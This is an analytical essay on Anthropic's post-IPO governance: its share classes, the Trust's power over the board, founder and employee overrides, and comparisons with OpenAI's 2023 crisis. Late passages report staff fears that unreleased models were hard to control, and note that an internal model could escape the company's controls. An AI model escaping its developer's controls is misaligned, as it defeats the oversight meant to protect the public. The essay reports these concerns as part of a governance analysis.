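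Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 range it had announced eight days earlier, and trading began the next day. It offered 980 million shares for about $81 billion, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The seven co-founders sold 23.65 million of those shares, and the rest were new.

Anthropic also sold $26 billion of stock privately to Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, the chip designers NVIDIA and AMD, the memory maker Micron and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. Zinner put the total at nearly $120 billion, including extra shares for the banks that managed the offering. The buyers received very little control over the company because Anthropic had separated the right to profits from the right to vote.

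| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the single share | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
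| T | The Trust, which holds the single share | The election and removal of Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few listed matters | No |

Such arrangements are common among technology companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cited figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Companies usually do this so that founders can sell shares without losing control. Anthropic's design is more unusual because it also gives control of most board seats to people with no financial stake in the company.

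### Who wins an ordinary vote

Holders of Class A and Class F stock elect the three directors the Trust does not choose. The Class F share has 50.1% of that vote, so the founders can fill all three seats even if every other shareholder votes against them. Anthropic warned investors that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

The founders' actual lead is larger, because they also own ordinary shares. Lichtenberg reported that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, which adds up to nearly 1.7 billion. He also reported that Anthropic had put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. That implies Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, and the founders own about a tenth of them.

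Amazon has 14.6% of the company's stock and Google has 13.4%. If all of that is Class N, their shares and the fund's make up a third of the company, so Class A is at most two-thirds. On these rough figures, the founders hold about 15% of the Class A shares, which adds about 7 percentage points to their 50.1% of the general vote and leaves about 43% for everyone else. The shares sold to the public in November carry only about 4%.

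Amazon and Google therefore have a claim to 28% of the profits but no say in electing directors. If they sold their Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares would generally become Class A stock and gain a vote. If both companies sold all their shares, the buyers would have about 15% of the general vote, far too little to outvote the founders.

This removes one danger that worried people about the old rules. An investor might have bought a large enough stake to dissolve the Trust, replaced the managers with people who cared only about profit, and sold the stake once the share price rose. An investor can no longer do this by buying shares on the market, because all Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the general vote while the founders' share exists.

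None of this gives the founders control of the Trust's four seats. Popular AI warned against adding the two powers together as if they were percentages of one vote, because the Trust elects its directors separately. The founders could win every general vote and still have a board with four of its seven members chosen by the Trust.

Suppliers can also put pressure on a company without votes. Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner pointed out that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, but found no evidence that a supplier had used these rights to influence the company.

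Anthropic also has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure. About $71 billion of that is due within a year of the end of September 2026. A director elected by the Trust who wanted to hold back a profitable model would have to consider how the company would pay these bills. The money from the listing makes a delay easier to afford, at least for a while.

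### When the founders disagree or leave

The company that holds the Class F share has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. A majority of them decides how to vote the share. With all seven present, a majority is four, so the Amodeis need two of the other five to win a vote.

If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose six founders remain and split three to three over a board candidate, and 60% of the Class A votes support the candidate. Then 60% of the Class F votes also go to the candidate, who wins. The Class A shareholders, who include the founders, therefore decide the outcome when the founders are deadlocked.

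According to Lichtenberg, the share expires after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company, so five of the seven would have to leave first. Until then, each departure can concentrate power among the founders who stay. If five remained, three could direct 50.1% of the general vote, and if three remained, two could. If the last three included both Amodeis, the brother and sister could control the general vote by themselves.

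The founders' financial interest could shrink greatly without reducing their votes. At the offer price, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave each with about $4 billion at the same price. Lichtenberg calculated that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. That makes the founders less dependent on the share price than most executives, but they would keep control while other people bore most of the financial cost of their mistakes.

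Once the Class F share expires, the Class A holders will have the whole general vote and will elect three directors. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees will still choose the other four. If Amazon and Google had sold all their stock by then, the buyers would have nearly 30% of the general vote, but that vote would still elect only a minority of the board.

Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders are gone. That could take decades, and the youngest founders may outlast every current trustee. The founders will probably control the general vote for Bernanke's whole time on the Trust.

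### The committee that can refuse a director

The Trust needs the consent of a committee of Anthropic's board to appoint or remove one of its four directors. If the committee refuses the Trust's choice, the employees decide by vote.

The founders will probably control the committee. Nasdaq normally leaves nominations to independent directors, but it exempts Anthropic because of the Trust's power over the board. That power therefore helps the founders sit on a committee that can reject the Trust's candidate.

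A single refusal can matter a great deal because this director may cast the deciding vote when the Trust's other three directors disagree with the founders' three.

The employee vote keeps the founders from having the final word. The trustees could propose someone the staff respect, such as a well-known safety researcher, and a committee that rejected that person would risk losing the vote in front of the whole company. The trustees may instead avoid a public contest by choosing someone the committee already likes. The committee would then have influenced the choice without refusing anyone, and outsiders would see only a routine appointment.

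### The founders and employees together

The most direct threat to the Trust comes from inside the company. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. This is one reason Class E stock exists. Anthropic issues it only to employees and limited it to a short list of matters.

Both groups must agree to override the Trust, so either can block an override. The co-founders cannot hold Class E stock, so they can't vote a second time as employees. If the founders' side follows the same rule as the Class F share, four of the seven co-founders could decide its vote for or against an override.

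The more employees who have to agree, the better their vote protects the trustees. With a simple majority, the founders would need to win only just over half of the employees' votes. If the requirement were as high as the old 85%, just over 15% of those votes could stop the Trust from being overruled.

Employees might well defend the trustees. Many join Anthropic because they worry about what AI could do, and a founder who tried to remove the trustees during a dispute about a dangerous model would have to explain why. Technical staff would also know more about the model than any shareholder.

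But employees are not independent of the people they would be voting with. Their managers ultimately report to the chief executive, who is one of the founders. Management decides whom to hire and dismiss, so over time it shapes who holds Class E stock. Many employees also own ordinary shares, and a long product delay could cost them a lot of money. Most of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, which is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's employees would side with the trustees.

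The new rules therefore leave the trustees less vulnerable to outside investors than they were in 2024, but more vulnerable to the people whose decisions they are supposed to check. Under the old rules, overruling the Trust took a very large majority of shareholders with different interests, and outside investors could take part. The founders and employees, by contrast, already work together every day, and the founders need only four people to settle their own position.

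### Changing the Trust's stock

The founders could also try to change the charter so that Class T stock no longer elected a majority of directors. Delaware law makes this hard without the Trust's consent. The board normally has to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, and the Trust elects most of the board. If an amendment would weaken the rights of one class of stock, the holders of that class generally get a separate vote. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so it could block the amendment in that vote.

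Overriding the Trust without the trustees' consent is therefore possible only if the charter already describes an event that takes away the Trust's powers, or if the trust agreement lets someone other than the trustees change how the Trust works. loops made a similar inference about the old documents. The trust agreement mattered so much to critics because, even if the charter fully protected the stock, another document could allow someone to replace the people who vote it.

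The founders' 50.1% would be enough to win the general shareholder vote on an amendment that needed a simple majority. They would also need a third of the Class A votes to reach two-thirds of the general vote, half to reach 75%, and about 70% to reach 85%. If the requirement were 85%, holders of just over 30% of the Class A votes could block the change.

These calculations also show why the old 85% figure is misleading today. Before the listing, it meant very broad agreement among shareholders, but in the new general vote the founders alone would have 50.1%.

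As a listed company, Anthropic cannot easily keep such a fight secret, because American securities rules generally require it to report a director's departure or a charter amendment within four business days. The trustees did not have that protection when Stein-Perlman wrote about them. Disclosure would not stop an override, but customers, regulators and employees would soon learn of it.

### Should anyone be able to overrule the trustees?

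Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can refuse when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its promise to develop AI responsibly. On paper, the trustees can do so by choosing directors who will refuse. The founders and employees can then reject the trustees' decision.

Critics can fairly object that this gives power over the Trust to people it is meant to check. The Trust chooses most of the board that supervises Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president, yet the Amodeis have two of the seven votes among the founders who can help to overrule the Trust. They are most likely to want an override in a serious dispute with the trustees, which is when the trustees' independence is supposed to matter.

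The power to overrule the Trust could influence the trustees even if the founders never use it. For example, three trustees might want to replace a director who supports a risky release. If they expect the founders and staff to overrule them and permanently weaken the Trust, they may settle for a private warning. Each such compromise could be sensible, but several would turn the Trust into an advisory body without any change to its documents.

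Defenders of the override start from the Trust's small size. If electing directors takes the same majority as choosing a new trustee, three people could replace three of the seven directors of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The trustees might be careless or badly advised, or they might come to share a belief about AI that hardly anyone else accepts. Because they choose their own successors, they would be very hard to remove without an override.

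Fried and Reiter compared Anthropic with Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board Unilever had no way to dismiss during their dispute. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the two scholars considered Anthropic's structure a better model than OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. They thought this gave Anthropic a way out if the tension between its mission and its investors became unbearable, although they did not think it had resolved that tension.

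However, Fortune's article appeared on the day Anthropic confidentially filed for its listing, almost five months before the new charter became public, and the scholars were praising a power that belonged to investors. If the founders and employees now hold that power, as Mowshowitz's reading suggests, the scholars' argument only partly supports the new design. An override could still end a destructive deadlock, but outside investors, who supplied most of the money and would lose most from reckless trustees, could not start one. If they thought the founders and the trustees were both wrong, they could do little except sell their shares.

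There is a case for not letting investors overrule the Trust. In *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the Irish Times expected Anthropic to ask shareholders for patience during its first years on the stock market while it spent billions. Impatient shareholders might abolish the Trust after a few bad quarters if they had the power. The founders have worked on AI safety for years and set up the Trust themselves, so they have some reason to protect it.

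Anthropic had no ideal candidate for the power to overrule the Trust. Investors want a return on their money, the founders run the company, and the employees work for the founders. The trustees are the only group in the share structure with neither a financial stake nor a job at Anthropic, but they are the ones who might need correcting. A court or public agency would be more neutral, but a company cannot easily have a public body judge whether its trustees have chosen good directors.

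Requiring two groups to agree is a reasonable answer to this problem, as long as the second group is really free to say no. Anthropic could make the employees' consent more convincing by holding a secret ballot, giving the trustees time to make their case to the staff, and publishing the result. Without such protections, an employee vote called by their own chief executive would be weak evidence that the trustees had been wrong.

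When Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, Congress could change the law that gave the Fed its powers, and some members threatened to do so after the 2008 crisis. But Congress answered to voters, and the banks the Fed supervised could not overrule it by winning over the Fed's staff or their own. At Anthropic, by contrast, the people who can overrule him include the executives his chosen directors are meant to oversee.

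## Would the trustees stand up to the company in a crisis?

The trustees can replace three of Anthropic's directors on their own authority, but there is no public record of them opposing the company's leaders. The closest comparable case was at OpenAI in November 2023, when a board with a clear right to dismiss its chief executive did so, then took him back within days.

### How OpenAI's board lost

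A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Investors had no vote, and the nonprofit's directors elected their own successors. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone.

On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chair and resigned that evening. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

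Investors spent the weekend pressing the board to change its mind. The directors refused, and on Sunday night they brought in an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

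Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

OpenAI's directors lost even though they had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman. Much of the company's value lay in the knowledge of its researchers, who could resign. If they had left, the nonprofit would have controlled an almost empty company, while the same people built the same technology at Microsoft under a board that answered to shareholders. So even a director who cared only about the mission had a reason to give in. The directors did give in, although according to the employees' letter the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

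The staff could make such a threat because Microsoft was ready to employ them. Many also stood to lose money, since they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors had told the staff very little about their reasons for acting.

That silence makes OpenAI an imperfect guide to how Anthropic's staff would react. As Stokel-Walker noted, an independent review later blamed the dismissal on a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. OpenAI's staff never had to choose between their chief executive and a specific warning about a dangerous model. Anthropic's staff might react differently if the trustees gave them such a warning.

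The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen linked OpenAI's mix of nonprofit and business to board friction, a "management coup" and a "superalignment defection". Superalignment was OpenAI's team for keeping very capable AI under control, and its two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. After a failed confrontation, a company may therefore have fewer people willing to object next time.

### Would the same pressure work at Anthropic?

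| | OpenAI in November 2023 | Anthropic in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The directors themselves | The trustees choose three and nominate a fourth; shareholders, led by the founders, elect three |
| Who informs the people in charge of oversight | The company's managers | The company's managers, through briefings and reports that the safety policy requires |
| What employees hold | A financial interest but no vote | Ordinary shares in many cases, and Class E stock that votes on a few matters |
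| Where a dismissed chief executive could go | Microsoft, which had offered him a job | A competitor or a new company of his own |

At OpenAI, the same few people dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then faced the revolt. At Anthropic, the trustees elect directors, and the directors would dismiss the chief executive. If some directors began to waver, the trustees could replace them. But a dismissal would take longer if the trustees had to change the board first. OpenAI's directors caught Altman by surprise, whereas Anthropic's leaders would have days or weeks to win over staff and investors.

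OpenAI's directors complained mainly of poor information. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the board, so they are further from the company's daily work than those directors were. They have a written right to briefings and Risk Reports, but both come from the company whose judgment they may need to question.

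OpenAI's employees had no vote, so they put pressure on the board by threatening to resign. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's employees and founders can together overrule the Trust, the employees may be able to defeat the trustees by voting, without leaving their jobs. They could also protect the trustees by voting against the founders, whereas an OpenAI employee who agreed with the board could do little except refuse to sign a letter that nearly every colleague had signed.

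The stock market adds a pressure that OpenAI's directors did not face. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, so a 10% fall from the offer price of $83 would erase about $140 billion in market value. Employees would bear part of that loss and see it within minutes of the news.

Anthropic can afford to delay a launch. Mowshowitz calculated from the October prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, and that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. Sharma proposed that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve any launch. About $71 billion of Anthropic's long-term commitments fall due within a year, or roughly $18 billion every 90 days. The company could pay that from its cash, and it could keep selling its other models while it held back a new one.

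### What a dismissed chief executive could take with him

If Dario Amodei left to start a new company, he could take Anthropic employees with him, though he could not lawfully take Anthropic's models or trade secrets. California generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and Anthropic began when a group of researchers left OpenAI together. Even after the donations he has promised, Amodei could pay for the new company's early months himself.

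However, his fellow founders would have a reason to stay. If he and four others left, the founders' special share would expire, while the Trust would keep its right to choose four directors. A walkout by the founders would strengthen the trustees' legal position, but it would also leave the company much weaker.

If most of the senior researchers left with the founders, they could build a similar model at a company with no Trust. Trustees who want to stop a dangerous release therefore have to consider whether blocking it would only move it to another company. The same concern led OpenAI's board to back down.

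### Reasons for the trustees to be firm

The trustees own no shares in Anthropic. They have careers elsewhere and don't need the company's approval to remain respected in their fields. Bernanke, for example, had chaired the Federal Reserve and won a Nobel prize before he joined.

The trustees' reputations also give them a power that isn't in any charter, which is to resign and publicly explain why. Bernanke could do this without the support of a majority of the trustees. If he left over a dangerous model, investors, regulators and Anthropic's staff would hear about it the same day. A duty of confidentiality might limit what he could say, but even a short statement would be hard for the company to ignore. Each trustee could do this only once, and it would leave the decision to those who remained. None of the five trustees who have left so far did so in public protest.

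The trustees also choose their own successors. Dario Amodei cannot dismiss a trustee, and shareholders cannot vote one out in an ordinary election. If the trustees were united, they could therefore oppose the company for years, unless the founders and employees overruled them.

### Reasons for them to yield

The trustees work part-time. Even if they meet every week, as the Financial Times reported, they have only a few hours to examine decisions that Anthropic's managers work on all day. A trustee who merely suspects that a release is unwise will find it hard to keep opposing it when a manager can present test results, customer contracts and prepared answers to objections.

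Because trustees serve one-year terms, colleagues who value a good relationship with management may soon replace a lone dissenter with someone easier to work with. Trustees also have reason to stay on good terms with the company's leaders because the company has an informal say over new trustees and might offer them an executive job like Cuéllar's.

Fear of blame would also make it harder for the trustees to stand firm. If they stop a release, the lost sales are easy to count, but nobody can prove that a disaster would have followed. Critics would call them reckless, as many did with OpenAI's directors. If they allow a release and nothing goes wrong, hardly anyone will notice. Bernanke acted boldly under heavy criticism in 2008, but everyone could already see that emergency, whereas the trustees would have to act before any damage had occurred.

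The trustees' friendly agreement with Anthropic may be a greater danger than any fear of opposing it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described the AI industry to Ortutay as an echo chamber whose members sincerely believe they are working for the good of humanity. She said someone immersed in it might not ask the right questions about public benefit. It helps that the trustees come from outside Silicon Valley, but much of what they learn about Anthropic's models comes from people inside the industry.

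Outsiders would also find it difficult to make passive trustees do their duty. Sharma explained that shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and they must keep that stake until the lawsuit ends. The votes attached to the founders' special share don't count toward the total. On a rough count, 10% could be as many as 1.1 billion ordinary shares, more than Anthropic sold in its November offering. The company, the founders' holding company and the voting trustees can also enforce the agreement, but they are the least likely to complain that the Trust is too passive.

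### What scholars said in 2026

Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also noted that the founders helped choose the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He had not found an explicit rule in the prospectus giving the board the final say on whether to release a dangerous model. In a crisis, the trustees and the company might therefore argue about who should decide before they discussed safety.

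In November, on a podcast introduced in Frazier (2026), *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, he and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicted sharply with profit. Tallarita studies this problem in ordinary companies. He and his Harvard colleague Lucian Bebchuk had earlier argued that corporate leaders have little reason to sacrifice shareholders' returns for anyone else, because their pay and careers depend on shareholders.

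Anthropic's design removes that incentive from the trustees, but the directors may still have it. Anthropic describes the trustees, but not the directors they elect, as financially disinterested. As directors, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan would vote on a delay, and all three have spent at least part of their careers in business.

At the end of October, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) argued in *Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test* that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". In mid-November he told Ortutay that the listing might make Anthropic more open, because public companies face more questions and have good reason to answer them. Sarah Kreps was more cautious. She thought the real test would come when the public benefit became costly, and wondered whether competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions would lead American companies to relax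 their own.

OpenAI has since given its overseers more direct power than Anthropic's trustees have. In an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, it said the safety committee of its controlling nonprofit could halt a model's release even if the model met the company's own safety thresholds. The nonprofit can also appoint and remove every director of the business. Paul Christiano, the only technical AI safety researcher to have served on Anthropic's Trust, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026.

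Ellen Aprill, a senior scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought this agreement offered stronger protection than OpenAI's earlier proposals. But many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the business's board, and she told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees have less power over releases but are better protected from that temptation. OpenAI's committee could stop a release in one vote, though it too would have to face the staff and investors afterwards.

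### The decision to drop the promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous for its protections to handle. This was the most important change to its safety policy since it published the first version in September 2023.

Anthropic had then compared the policy with the safety tests that carmakers and aircraft makers run before selling a product. Under the original rules, it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It hoped that other companies would adopt similar rules and compete to be safer, which it called a "race to the top". By 2026 it no longer thought that stopping while other companies continued would make the world safer. Mowshowitz found the same position in the October prospectus, where Anthropic was willing to accept embedded evaluators even if other companies didn't,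 but wanted any broader slowdown to cover the whole industry.

Since 2023, Anthropic's rules had required the board to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. If the company followed those rules, the trustees gave their views before the board voted. There is no public record of what they said.

The Trust was in a weak position at the time. It had three members, and Cuéllar had joined only in January. Liddell became a director that month, so the Trust had chosen at most three of the six sitting directors. If the tie-breaking rule that loops described in October already applied, Dario Amodei could have passed the change even if all the Trust's directors had voted against it.

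The trustees may also have agreed with him. The argument against stopping alone is serious, and independent people could accept it without giving in to pressure. In April, Anthropic gave the trustees the right to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports. They might have asked for this in return for accepting the weaker policy, but no public evidence connects the two decisions.

Whatever the trustees thought of the change, it made a future confrontation harder for them. Under the old policy, a trustee could have pointed to a written promise and asked why the company was breaking it, an objection that employees, journalists and directors would all have understood. Now a trustee usually has to argue that the company has misjudged a risk, and the managers on the other side know the model better. The exception is when a Risk Report relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, because the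 trustees must approve such a report.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the company's February decision to abandon its commitment to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

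Anthropic had already answered the question of pausing when it changed the policy in February. The accusation about self-improving AI is harder to answer. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan was to have AI build better AI, and that the business would lose to its rivals otherwise.

The signatories did not all want the same thing. Some were safety researchers, and others were accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The long list of names is therefore better evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of what the company should do next. The statement is still awkward for the trustees, because their job is to hold Anthropic to its mission and many well-informed people believe the company has strayed from it. The trustees could disagree, but they would be more convincing if they explained why in public.

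### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Six days later, a report showed that some of the doubts came from inside the company. Mills (2026) wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more capable than anything on sale and had been hard to control even in internal tests.

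*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) reports that employees were debating whether the companies should keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited group, or stop training more powerful models altogether. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that staff also accused managers of putting the race ahead of safety.

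Anthropic replied that keeping a model in-house did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. The first point is right, because a model used only by Anthropic's own researchers can still damage systems, escape the company's controls or help build a more dangerous successor.

The trustees' response to any of this is not public. The safety policy entitles them to regular briefings, so they should have known about the models before the press did. They may have urged the company to hold the models back, accepted its plans, or still been waiting for evidence.

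The report weakens one reason to expect the trustees to give way. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, nearly all the staff wanted him back. Trustees who opposed a release at Anthropic in late 2026 would have found many employees already worried about the same models. Those employees could supply the technical arguments the trustees lack, and their votes could help prevent an override. But worried employees can also own shares, and someone who tells a reporter about their fears may not vote against the founders.

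If Anthropic keeps its strongest models to itself, the trustees will matter more, because customers and most independent researchers won't be able to find the models' faults.

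## How did observers read the appointment?

Commentators in July 2026 judged Bernanke's appointment without seeing the trust agreement or the new charter, which became public only in October. Most thought Anthropic wanted to benefit from his credibility. They disagreed about whom the company hoped to impress and whether a famous trustee would change anything it did.

Reuters and Quartz mostly repeated the announcement. The interpretations came from a handful of technology and business writers, most of them at Chinese outlets.

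### Reassuring investors before the listing

杨 of Wallstreetcn suggested that recruiting a central banker with crisis experience might be meant to show outsiders, before the listing, that Anthropic was soundly governed. 字母榜 wrote that Bernanke had raised the company's standing and that nobody now looked able to stop its share sale.

The dates fit this explanation. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in late May, the company confidentially filed for its listing on 1 June, and it announced Bernanke's appointment on 9 July. Anthropic also published a blog post about the filing. In *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, Garfinkle (2026) took the post as a signal that the company wanted people to notice.

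The timing is consistent with this motive but doesn't prove it. The trustees, who made the appointment, own no shares, so a successful listing would not make them richer. They also had two empty seats for most of the first half of 2026 and would have needed new members anyway. Anthropic's managers had more to gain from the timing, but outsiders don't know how much they influenced the choice when the trustees consulted them.

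Anthropic also had plenty of willing investors. Garfinkle described "relentless" demand for the May funding round, which raised $65 billion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, published the day after the filing, predicted that most large institutions would spread their money across the big AI companies anyway.

Axios did see one weakness, which was that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic has to balance their interests against its mission. Bernanke's appointment could reassure them that sensible people held power over the board, but it also reminded them that they would not hold that power themselves.

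Knowing when the trustees first approached Bernanke would help only a little in judging whether a possible listing motivated his appointment, because the press was already reporting on one in December 2025. Christopher Stubbs's appointment was also conveniently timed, coming five days before Anthropic filed its first public prospectus. The timing of the two appointments makes that motive more plausible, though both also filled empty seats.

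### Answering the bank regulators

Alina Maria Stan of The Next Web thought that appointing someone who had managed a financial crisis looked like an attempt to gain credibility with regulators, who feared that Mythos could endanger the banking system.

The alarm began in April, when Anthropic disclosed that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Fed chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to an urgent meeting in Washington, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence showed that officials were worried about the whole financial system, rather than just continuing the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

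A week later Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech at Columbia University that Mythos could "crack the whole cyber risk world open". *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), a paper from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, described the official response that month as the first time global financial regulators had treated an AI laboratory as important to financial stability. City AM reported in *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos* that Bailey then pushed for Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the G20 countries.

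On 7 July, two days before the appointment, the European Central Bank gave euro zone banks until 31 October to submit plans for defending against AI-enabled attacks, Canepa reported for Reuters. The same day, Bailey called the European warning sensible but said his own approach was "not about issuing edicts", and Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wanted lighter oversight of less risky uses of AI.

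The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that watches for dangers to the whole financial system, was more alarmed. It had raised its assessment of cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It warned that a large disruption could destroy trust in financial institutions and cause runs.

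The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) described how attackers could exploit software flaws faster than banks could repair them, and how hurried repairs could themselves cause outages. The committee also worried about AI companies' share prices and rapidly growing debts. If investors lost confidence in the companies' future profits, share prices could fall, and hedge funds that had bought shares with borrowed money could make the fall worse.

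Bernanke knows bank runs and the dangers of debt better than any other subject. He had also worked with the Bank of England, which asked him in 2023 to review its forecasting. If the trustees wanted a colleague whom central bankers would take seriously, few people would have been a better choice.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want the appointment. The Next Web mentioned that the company had built a $1.5 billion pipeline into Wall Street. Regulators were also watching how heavily banks depended on a few AI suppliers. By 2024, the three largest outside providers accounted for 44% of the third-party AI models in use at British financial firms, up from 18% in 2022, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*.

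However, Bernanke could do little about what the regulators wanted, which was mostly for banks to repair their systems faster. Euro zone banks had no access to Mythos in July, and a trustee could not give it to them. Anthropic did not need him to introduce it to American officials either, because it had discussed the model's hacking abilities with them before releasing the model to a few companies in April.

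The statements of 7 July almost certainly came too late to prompt the appointment. The alarm in April could have prompted it, but Anthropic mentioned neither Mythos nor bank security when it announced that Bernanke was joining. The regulators' worries make him a useful trustee, but there is no direct evidence that the trustees chose him for that reason.

### Calming relations with Washington

Anthropic had two disputes with the Trump administration that summer. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. In June, Mythos and another powerful model, Fable, went off the market for a time because of a dispute over the security of Anthropic's products. The government had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 by the start of July.

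杨 linked these disputes to the appointment, arguing that under such pressure, the quality of Anthropic's governance would directly affect its chances of going public. The Next Web saw the appointment as part of Anthropic's wider habit of seeking out influential people, which included repeated meetings with senior officials and a call at the G7 for a US-led AI coalition.

Bernanke was an odd choice if the aim was to win over the Trump administration. A Republican president first made him Fed chair, but in 2025 he sided with Lisa Cook when President Trump tried to dismiss her from the Fed. Chris Liddell, the Anthropic director who had worked in Trump's White House, had much better connections. Anthropic hired Cuéllar in August to manage its relations with the government.

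Bernanke might have been more useful with other people in Washington. In early June, Axios noted that Democrats could win back Congress within months of Anthropic's listing. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a public fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted a tax on data centres. A former Fed chair whom President Obama had reappointed could speak with some authority to politicians worried about AI's effects on the economy. This is speculation, since Anthropic gave him no lobbying role.

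### A real check or only a signal?

The Next Web called the appointment "both substance and signal". It gave the arguments for each but did not name the supporters and sceptics it described.

Supporters thought trustees with no financial stake were a meaningful check on the company. The Next Web added that a name like Bernanke's "raises the reputational cost of ignoring them". If Anthropic's leaders ignored him and he complained publicly, the financial press would cover it much more widely than a complaint from a little-known trustee.

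Ignoring Bernanke would hurt Anthropic's reputation only if outsiders found out. The trustees give their advice in private, so the company could ignore him many times without such harm unless he spoke publicly or resigned. The harm would also depend on what he objected to. The public would probably believe him if he said Anthropic was hiding evidence of job losses, but if he said it had tested a model badly, its managers could fairly answer that he was not an expert.

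His reputation can also help Anthropic even if the company changes nothing. If the trustees stay quiet about a controversial release, many people will assume that Bernanke examined it and was satisfied, even if he had doubts or lost a vote.

There was also a legal reason for doubt in July, when Fortune's report that investors could terminate the Trust was only a month old.

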